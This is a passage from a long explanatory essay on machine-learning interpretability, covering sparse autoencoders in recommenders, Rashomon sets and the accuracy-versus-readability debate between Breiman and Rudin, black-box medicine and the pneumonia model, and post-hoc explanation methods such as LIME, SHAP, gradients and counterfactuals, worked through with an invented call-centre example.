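
| Concept | Matrix factorization | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Children's films | 88% | 98% |
| Drama | 98% | 65% |
| Action | 60% | No unit found |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |

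The 65% for drama is less impressive than it looks, because dramas made up 47% of the data points in the larger collection of film ratings that Klenitskiy and colleagues used. The measure also covers only the films at the top of a unit's list, so a "comedy" unit could score 100% and still fail to activate for most comedies.

So the embeddings contain recognizable concepts, at least for some genres. It is less clear whether a list of those concepts can usefully explain a recommendation. At the setting that Klenitskiy and colleagues chose as the most interpretable, an average of 102 autoencoder units were active at each step. The layer they were explaining has only 64 numbers, so the full explanation contained more values than the layer itself. A stronger penalty reduced the average to 29 active units, but it also reduced the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder accounted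 for from 96% to 85%.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, measured this trade-off more fully by training 288 sparse autoencoders on two kinds of recommender, ELSA and MultVAE. In one version of ELSA, which describes each user with 1,024 numbers, they replaced those numbers with a few active units. Film rankings kept 87% of their original quality with eight units and 94% with 32. MultVAE was much harder to rebuild without losing accuracy. As Arviv and colleagues gave more weight to matching the recommender's scores, the rebuilt rankings became more faithful, but beyond a certain point the units became harder to interpret.

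Researchers can also change a unit's value and see what the system recommends. Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the science-fiction unit for a user who mostly got action films and thrillers. A moderate increase added some science fiction, and an extreme one filled the list with it. Across users, modest changes usually reduced ranking accuracy by less than 10%. Spišák and colleagues could steer ELSA in a similar way, but steering MultVAE with the unit that best represented each tag failed completely because many tags shared the same unit. They concluded that earlier work had been too optimistic about adding autoencoders to any recommender. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) applies the approach to one fault, recommenders' tendency to favour items that are already popular.

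*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) reports the weakest effect. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 50 units on embeddings of Amazon fashion products and identified six units that responded to women's clothing. Multiplying these six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. The test covered 50 recommendations for each of 50 users, so one percentage point is about 25 of 2,500 products. The researchers call this causal validation, but they don't report what happens when someone scales six other units, and a shift this small needs that comparison. Larger multipliers did move the share further in the same direction.

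All of these recommenders are far smaller than the one behind a large social network. The results make it plausible that X's ranking model contains a direction for football, but nobody outside X can look for it while the company withholds the live model.

### What the methods miss

A high interpretability score doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder's units reflect computation the network has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders on language models with randomized parameters. In several settings, the usual interpretability scores were about as high as for trained models.

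Researchers usually can't check whether an autoencoder has found the right features in a real network, because nobody has a list of them. They can check on artificial data, where the features are known. In one such test with 128 features, an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of units active recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 units active and only 23.4% when it kept 50. For a real model, researchers don't know which setting is right.

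Two faults also make individual units misleading. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several units. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a unit for the *Star Wars* series and separate units for Episode I and Episode IV. In feature absorption, a specialized unit activates in place of a broader one for some inputs. For example, an "animation" unit might not activate for a Japanese animated film because another unit already covers Japanese animation. An inspector would then wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the film as animated. Arviv and colleagues and Alfasi and colleagues both used a nested design in which the first few units must reconstruct the input on their own, which should reduce absorption.

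Simpler methods are often as good as autoencoders when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the same activations using genre labels. Its average correlation with the genres was 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder, and it steered recommendations about equally well. In a test of making a language model answer in a chosen language, a method that used differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the version that went through an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage in exploration, because they can find a concept such as *Star Wars* without a researcher deciding in advance to look for it.

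When Lamsiyah and colleagues published their survey in October 2026, researchers had many working examples but no general way to certify an explanation. The survey recommends judging four things separately: whether the method recovers the real concepts, whether their names are accurate, whether the model uses them as claimed, and whether they help with a task. A unit can be useful for steering even when the account of how the model uses it is wrong, which is a problem for audits that rely on a model's internals.

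### Whether the opacity is temporary

The best argument that opacity will pass is that a neural network hides nothing from its owner. Søgaard points out that a computer could print every step of a calculation, and that people fail to follow it only because there are too many steps. By his account a doctor is harder to inspect than a network, since no one can print out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. (For wait estimates and recommendations, though, the older alternative was often a readable formula, not a person.)

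If the difficulty is only the number of steps, it should shrink as tools improve. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes opacity as a practical matter of weighing the benefit of an output against the effort of checking how it was produced, though it allows that the problem might be deeper. That effort is already falling because language models can now label units that people once had to study by hand. Engineers can also train networks to be easier to trace, as the work on sparser transformers shows. In the recommender studies, recognizable concepts form even when the models are not trained to produce them, and Alfasi and colleagues conclude from their results that the opacity of embeddings "is not fundamental".

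The argument that some opacity is permanent accepts all of this and concerns the length of the explanation:

1. A person can take in only a short explanation.
2. A short explanation of a large model has to leave something out, unless the model's behaviour happens to have a short exact description.
3. Many things worth predicting, such as which post someone will like, probably depend on a great many small influences and have no such description.
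4. For these, any explanation that a person can take in will be wrong about some cases.

Better tools don't affect the first two steps. Søgaard illustrates the second with summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to drop most of the plot, and a half-page summary even more. He also notes that engineers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters from a network with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million parameters still has 50,000.

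The third step is the one that evidence could overturn. In the tests on ELSA, going from 8 active units to 32 raised the share of ranking quality from 87% to 94%. If researchers reached 100% with a dozen well-named units, a person could read everything that mattered in a user's description, and the argument would fail for that model. If the last few percent always took hundreds of units, the short list would still describe most recommendations well, but for the others it would give users an explanation that sounded right and left out the actual cause.

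## Whether accuracy requires opacity, and whether accuracy is enough

People who defend opaque models often claim both that the most accurate model for a task has to be complex and that nobody needs to understand a model that has proved accurate in tests. These claims are independent. A hospital might find that a readable model predicts as well as a neural network and still see no reason to read it. Or it might accept that the network is more accurate but refuse to use it because nobody can understand it.

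### Breiman's trees and forests

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better. His main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees, which he rated as highly readable, with random forests. These are six of his ten results:

| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Share of errors removed |
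|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

An earlier project had tried 18 methods on four of the ten datasets. Forests beat all of them on all four.

Breiman advised analysts to find the most accurate model first and then try to understand it, for instance by shuffling one input's values and measuring how much the error rises. He argued that an accurate black box gives more reliable information about the world than a readable formula that predicts badly.

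But his table doesn't show that readable models in general are less accurate. His trees came from CART, a 1984 method he had helped invent. CART picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Rudin objects in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a good small tree may exist even if CART can't find it. Newer algorithms can search for one in seconds or minutes.

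The size of the advantage also varies greatly. The shape of a letter is nearly enough to identify it, while eight measurements leave out much of what determines whether someone has diabetes. Rudin's reply to Breiman depends on this difference.

### Rashomon sets

Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people tell different stories about the same crime. Suppose that an analyst has 30 input variables and wants the best linear regression with five of them. The number of possible choices is

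30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506

An analyst normally picks the model with the lowest error, but many others usually come within 1% of that error. Breiman illustrated this with three equations. Only one input appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from different random values each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

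Because a great many models can be about equally accurate, Breiman distrusted anyone who infers the causes of something from a single well-fitting formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, drew the more hopeful conclusion that when there are so many such models, at least one of them is probably simple.

The set of these models has a formal definition:

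Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 31%. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the tolerance is typically a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

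Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when a large set of good models should contain a simple one. In their easiest case, the simple models are a random sample from the full class of models. If 1% of the full class is good, about 460 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one of them is good. If only 0.1% is good, it takes about 4,600. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample in practice, so they also give a more realistic condition, which requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it and models close to each other to have similar errors.

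Having many accurate models doesn't guarantee that any of them is easy to read. Reordering the units of a neural network, for instance, gives millions of models that are equally accurate and equally hard to read. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a version of the ratio that counts models with identical predictions as one.

### Why noise helps simple models

Rashomon sets tend to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that they depend on things the data don't contain. Whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job next month. Some arithmetic shows one way that noise helps simple models. Suppose that a complex model is wrong in 2% of cases and a simple one in 6%, and that chance then reverses a share ρ of the outcomes. Each model's new error is

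ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error

With ρ = 0.3, the errors become 30.8% and 32.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another route, which goes through the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
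2. A complex model therefore does worse on new cases than on its training data.
3. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to a simpler type of model.
4. Among these simpler models, a larger share are close to the best one.

They proved the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

An analyst can't verify in advance that a good simple model exists, because that depends on errors in cases nobody has seen yet. Finding one can also take a lot of computation. But the analyst can quickly check whether several standard methods get almost the same score on a dataset. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

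### Evidence from tables of data

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. Her team's algorithm produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

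COMPAS and the short list had similar rates of both kinds of error on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If a clerk enters 1% of the facts wrongly, 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one mistake. The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret model, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it.

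Credit scoring provides a closer test. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. Years earlier at the same company, Hoadley had built a scorecard with 27 characteristics and 162 weights that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers such results the norm.

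Broader comparisons used to support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. In the Rotterdam call centre, the neural network's typical error was only about 3 seconds smaller than that of the readable splines.

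The type of readable model can matter a great deal. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several, including a new one that adds up 15 simple hills and valleys, each drawn over at most two inputs:

| Model | Error, bike rentals | Error, California house prices | Ranking score, diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.825 |
| Additive, one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.829 |
| Additive, with pairs of inputs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.831 |
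| Koike's 15 hills and valleys | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.824 |

(The ranking score is the measure that Al-Shakhshir used for callers who hang up. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.)

For diabetes, the four models predict almost equally well. For bike rentals, adding pairs of inputs to the linear model cuts its error by about two-thirds, probably because the effect of one input depends on another. The hour of the day, for instance, is likely to matter differently on working days and at weekends. An analyst who tried only a linear model would conclude that readable models predict rentals badly.

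The most accurate model in the table is less readable than it sounds. Koike argues that its fitted surfaces for pairs of inputs are too irregular for an expert to check against what they know. The simpler hills are easier to check but raise the error for bike rentals from 49.4 to 66.0. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact at once, though they remain competitive with neural networks on small tabular datasets.

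*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest comparison of readable models, tested 16 methods on 216 tables of data. It compared them only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, analysts lose by choosing a readable model. Formulas found by computer search and additive models built from small trees did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories, so an analyst may need to try several for that task.

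### Networks trained in advance on other tables

Since 2025, the strongest evidence against Rudin's view has come from a new kind of neural network. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on a very large number of tables. Given a new table with some known outcomes, it predicts the missing ones without further training. Its developers say it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows (*TabPFN*, 2025).

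*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks methods for tables of data. One of its measures, called improvability, is calculated for each dataset as

(method's error − best method's error) / method's error × 100%

and then averaged over the datasets. Linear models had an improvability of 30.6% even after tuning and averaging several of them, compared with 6.4% for the leading neural network. Suppose that a linear model has a ranking score of 0.90 on a yes–no task, and count its distance from a perfect 1 as its error. An improvability of 30.6% then means that the best method would score about 0.93.

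*TabArena* also uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means the better method should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. The leading network was rated 650 points above the linear models, which corresponds to about 42 wins for each loss.

The leading methods have changed quickly. By November 2026, LimiX-2 had taken the lead on the benchmark's 51 datasets, followed by Kumo-Tabular, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). *TabAbax* (2026) reports an improvability of 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular on the 13 datasets that require predicting a number, so Kumo-Tabular was usually the best method or very close to it.

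Some studies compare the new networks with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are also opaque. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and a standard boosted-tree method averaged 0.828. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat another boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 datasets used to predict which borrowers default. Rudin and Hoadley found no advantage for black boxes in credit.

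These results make it hard to accept Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems". But they don't show how much accuracy people lose by choosing a readable model. Linear models are the weakest readable alternatives, as Koike's bike-rental example shows, and the studies of boosted trees compare one black box with another. An average over 51 datasets also mixes noisy problems with predictable ones.

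*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the more basic objection that benchmarks keep the data fixed, while a real team can read its model, find a mistake in the data and fit the model again. Rudin's team did this with the New York power records. Different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on the same data, and correcting the data helped much more. No benchmark with fixed data can measure that benefit, but the benefit also depends on having experts who will read the model.

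The new networks are no easier to interpret than other transformers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside them but describes understanding of how they make predictions as very limited.

### Images, language and long histories

For images and language, nobody has found a fully readable model that is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks. The gap was already visible on Breiman's digits, where a single tree misclassified 17.1%, a forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. Rudin agrees that enormous networks dominate both fields. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

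Rudin's team has tried to make image networks partly readable. One of its networks identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But a neural network still computes how similar two heads are, so an inspector can see which training picture was matched but not why the two scored as similar.

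*Interpretable Machine Learning* uses such networks to answer a familiar thought experiment, in which a patient has to choose between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human. It argues that an interpretable robot would remove the need to choose. That is true, but the patient still has to choose until someone builds one.

Noise can't fully explain why readable models do well on some problems and badly on others. They do badly at predicting the next word in a sentence or whether someone will like a post, though both are often uncertain. Rudin's theory also requires that a simple model can come close to a complex one in accuracy, and that condition probably fails on these problems. A short formula can use age and number of arrests directly because each means something on its own, but a pixel or a single past click means very little until a model combines it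 with many others.

It is hardest to judge whether accuracy requires opacity when models use long histories of behaviour. In one academic comparison, simple methods beat 11 of 12 neural recommenders, but the datasets were small. No readable model is known to be as accurate as the model behind a feed like X's, though outsiders cannot test one there.

### London's argument from medicine

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the view that tested accuracy can be enough in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument is roughly this:

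1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered its mechanism, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood.
2. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works.
3. What justifies a treatment is therefore careful testing of its results.
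4. Doctors should hold predictive models to the same standard.
5. If they had to use interpretable models, they would sometimes have to choose a less accurate one, and its extra mistakes would harm patients.
6. So doctors may use an opaque model for any task on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The reasoning seemed sound, but in a randomized trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

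The fifth premise depends on the claim that accuracy requires complexity. That claim is plausible for X-rays, but for a short table of noisy measurements, a readable model may serve patients as well, or nearly as well, as a complex one.

The fourth premise's comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in every hospital, while a model can depend on local habits of record-keeping or treatment, which differ between hospitals and change over time. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and showed what kind of machine had taken them. Such a model could become much less accurate if a hospital bought new machines, even if its patients stayed the same.

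### The pneumonia model

Caruana's pneumonia project is a good test of London's argument because its researchers refused to use their most accurate model on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) reports that this model, a neural network, had a ranking score of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers considered it too risky because it had probably learned the same link between asthma and a lower risk of death that appeared in the readable rules.

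A standard accuracy test could not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they go straight to intensive care, but 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. (These numbers are invented.) The asthmatics in the test records also received intensive care, so a model that gives them a 5% risk is exactly right. The test measures

P(death | patient's condition, usual care)

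while a doctor who is deciding whom to admit needs

P(death | patient's condition, sent home)

If the hospital sends 1,000 asthmatics home because the model gives them a low risk, it should expect 200 deaths instead of 50.

London can reply that nobody had tested the model for that purpose. He wants to restrict models to tasks on which they have proved reliable, and this one had only predicted deaths under existing care. To justify using it for admissions, researchers would have to run a trial comparing its decisions with those of doctors. This reply is strong, and it shows that his standard requires much more than a high score on past records.

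But even a trial might miss the harm. Suppose the model decides on admission for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have asthma, and its mistake raises the expected deaths among those 50 from 2.5 to 10. If about 110 of the 1,000 would normally die, chance alone typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction, so 7 or 8 extra deaths would be hard to notice. Better decisions about other patients could also offset those deaths. Researchers would be more likely to see the harm if they compared the patients with asthma separately, but they would need a reason to do that, which the readable rule gave them.

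Reading a model is not a reliable safeguard either, because doctors might have missed an equally harmful rule that matched their beliefs.

### When conditions change after testing

A test measures how well a model performs on cases like those it includes. Hoadley pointed out that test cases usually come from the current population, while a company will use the model on future customers. Fair Isaac therefore rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. It also limited the influence of individual characteristics and forced the score to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased. Engineers can impose such limits much more easily on a model whose parts they understand.

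Hoadley also tested his 162-weight scorecard on customers from one, two and three years later, and it beat a shorter, more traditional scorecard every time. This suggests that a larger model need not be more fragile. It isn't evidence that readable models last longer than opaque ones, because both scorecards were readable.

Breiman agreed that models need new data when conditions change. Updating a model this way works well when outcomes are known quickly and don't depend on the prediction. For example, a call centre learns within minutes how long each caller waited, so it can keep testing an opaque model and replace it if its errors grow.

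A hospital can't do this so easily, because its doctors act on the predictions. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die, the doctors may treat that patient intensively and prevent the death. The records then make the prediction look wrong. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it may learn that similar patients are safe, which is how the asthma pattern arose.

Some decisions create conditions absent from past data. In his comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox asked how the number of cancer cases in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. A model could predict current cancer cases very accurately and still predict the effect of that cut badly. Cox argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process, and Breiman agreed.

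The pneumonia project eventually produced a model that was both accurate and readable. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. Its ranking score was 0.858, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. A doctor can find the asthma term in this model and remove it. In the invented example, removing it would give asthmatics a predicted risk of roughly 11%, the average. That is safer than predicting 5%, but still well below the 20% they would face at home. The repaired model would also look less accurate on the hospital's records, in which only 5% of asthmatics died.

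## Explaining a single output after the fact

Unlike Caruana's additive model, a neural network has no asthma term that a doctor could delete. People who want to know why it produced a particular output usually use a second program, which examines the output afterwards and produces a post-hoc explanation. This may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a coloured map over a photograph, or a sentence. The explanation is far shorter than the network's calculation, and its reader normally can't compare the two.

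*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. If a model gave a caller a long estimate mainly because it was Monday, but the call centre's software displayed "long queue" as the reason, most callers would accept this because queues do cause waits. The explanation would still be wrong about the model. The paper's own example is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. It learns what a good reason sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee that the text matches the model's calculation.

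### One call on a Monday

Suppose that a wait model has two inputs, the length of the queue and whether it is Monday, and gives these estimates in seconds (the numbers are invented):

| People in the queue | Ordinary day | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 120 | 180 |
| 8 | 180 | 300 |

Someone calls on a Monday when the queue length is 8, hears an estimate of 300 seconds, and asks why the estimate is so high. With this table, anyone can check an explanation by hand, which would be impossible for a network with ten inputs.

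Increasing the queue from 2 to 8 adds 120 seconds on an ordinary day and 210 on a Monday. Because the effect of each input depends on the other, there is more than one reasonable way to calculate how much of the 300 seconds is due to the queue.

### LIME: a simple formula for nearby cases

A complicated model may behave simply among cases that closely resemble each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many variations of the case, runs the model on each one, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. For a text, a variation leaves out some of the words. For a photograph, it greys out some of the patches. The fitted formula g minimizes

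Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's output for variation z, π(z) is a weight that is larger for variations closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty on formulas that are too long to read.

For the Monday call, a variation can change the queue to 2, change the day to an ordinary one, or do both. Suppose that the original call has a weight of 1 and that each change halves the weight. The best formula is then

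estimate ≈ 20 + 180 (if the queue is 8) + 90 (if it is Monday)

This gives 290 seconds for the actual call, which is close to the model's 300. But the answer depends on how quickly the weights fall, which the user chooses. If all four cases count equally, the queue gets 165 seconds and Monday gets 75. If the weights fall very steeply, the figures approach 210 and 120, which are the drops in the estimate when only the queue or only the day changes.

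When a model has many inputs, LIME can't try every variation, so it picks some at random, and two runs may produce different formulas for the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME's faithfulness on two kinds of readable model that used at most ten words to classify a review. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence for models of that type, but nobody knows the correct answers for the networks that people most need to explain. The researchers also described cases in which LIME must fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, greying out patches can't reveal that. If a model's output curves sharply even among very similar cases, no linear formula will be faithful.

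### SHAP: dividing the difference between two cases

Another way to explain the 300 seconds is to compare the call with a baseline, such as a queue of 2 on an ordinary day, and divide the extra 240 seconds between the two inputs. Changing the queue first adds 120 seconds, and changing the day then adds another 120. Changing the day first adds only 30, and changing the queue then adds 210. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is each input's average over all possible orders:

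queue = (120 + 210) / 2 = 165

Monday = (120 + 30) / 2 = 75

The longer queue alone adds 120 seconds, and Monday alone adds 30. The remaining 90 seconds appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, d is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs can form 1,024 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

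Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called these attributions SHAP values. They showed that no other way of giving each input one share has all three of these properties:

- The shares and the baseline output add up to the model's output, as in 60 + 165 + 75 = 300.
- An input that is missing from the case gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

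They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. In the example, these weights make the formula match both the baseline and the actual call exactly.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes someone has already decided what it means for an input to be absent. If the baseline is a queue of 5 on an ordinary day, the model estimates 120 seconds, which leaves 180 to divide. Changing the queue first adds 60, and then Monday adds 120. In the other order, Monday adds 60 and the queue adds 120. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 90. The queue's share was more than twice Monday's with the first baseline and is now equal to it, though the model and the call are the same.

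Many users compare a case with a set of past cases and average the results. Averaging the results from the two baselines attributes 127.5 seconds to the queue and 82.5 to Monday. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes a single baseline as perhaps the easiest to understand but raises the question of where to put it. Averaging avoids having to pick a single baseline, but someone still has to choose which past cases to include.

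The software can also treat an absent input as unknown and infer its value from the others. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that some published versions of this approach can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose that a model uses only the queue, and that a light on the wall is red whenever the queue is 8 and green whenever it is 2. If the model estimates 180 seconds for a queue of 8 and 60 seconds for a queue of 2, and both are equally common, the average estimate is 120 seconds. When the queue is 8, learning either the queue or the colour of the light raises the expected estimate to 180 seconds, and learning the other adds nothing. The queue and the light therefore each get 30 seconds of credit, even though the model doesn't use the light.

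A more basic problem is that people may misread a Shapley value as how much the output would change if that one input were different. A manager who sees "Monday: 75 seconds" could easily conclude that the caller would have waited 75 seconds less on an ordinary day. But for a queue of 8, the model's estimate would fall by 120 seconds, from 300 to 180.

### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. On a Monday, the estimate rises by 120 seconds as the queue grows from 5 to 8 people, so the gradient at 8 is probably about 40 seconds per person. This approximates the effect of one more caller and needs no baseline. Gradients reveal little about the effect of Monday, because the day of the week can't change by a small amount.

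Gradients are easy to compute for a neural network because backpropagation already calculates similar quantities during training. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used them to explain image classifiers. The gradient gives one number per pixel, and displaying these numbers as brightness produces a map of where small changes would most affect the classification.

A gradient can be zero even when an input matters a great deal. If a wait model never gives an estimate above 300 seconds, one more caller makes no difference at a queue of 20, although the queue is the reason for the long estimate. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual case:

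attribution = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

Like Shapley values, these attributions depend on the baseline and add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't explain how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. For the Monday call, the centre could say, "If there had been 5 people in the queue instead of 8, your estimate would have been 180 seconds," or, "If you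 had called with the same queue on an ordinary day, your estimate would have been 180 seconds."

Both statements are exactly true of the model, and the centre can confirm them by rerunning it. They don't divide the 300 seconds between the inputs or describe the network's calculation.

Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, because different kinds of change, such as three fewer people in a phone queue and a different day of the week, have no natural common scale. The smallest change may also be useless to the caller, who can't shorten the queue but can call on another day. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

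A counterfactual shows how the model's output would change if its inputs were different, but acting on it may not produce that result. For example, a caller who waits until Tuesday to avoid a long queue may still find 12 people in it because other callers had the same idea.

### Do gradient maps depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can correctly highlight the bird in a photograph even if the method only traced outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. If the map stays the same in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned. The first test replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training pictures, trains a new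 network to memorize the wrong labels, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the network's parameters were replaced with random values, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training data.

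With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible in the map even after the researchers had randomized many layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. But the signs of the map's values changed almost as soon as the randomization began. Someone judging the maps by eye could therefore have mistaken an explanation of a ruined network for one of a working network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that these results depend on the task. The researchers made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different. So a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still be useful for other pictures. But the researchers knew which object was correct only because they had made the pictures.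 For real photographs, nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

### When explanations disagree

These are the explanations of the Monday call so far:

| Method | Queue | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, each change halves the weight | 180 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Shapley, baseline queue of 2 | 165 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Shapley, baseline queue of 5 | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Gradient | About 40 seconds per person | Not meaningful |
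| Counterfactual | 5 people instead of 8 would give 180 seconds | An ordinary day would give 180 seconds |

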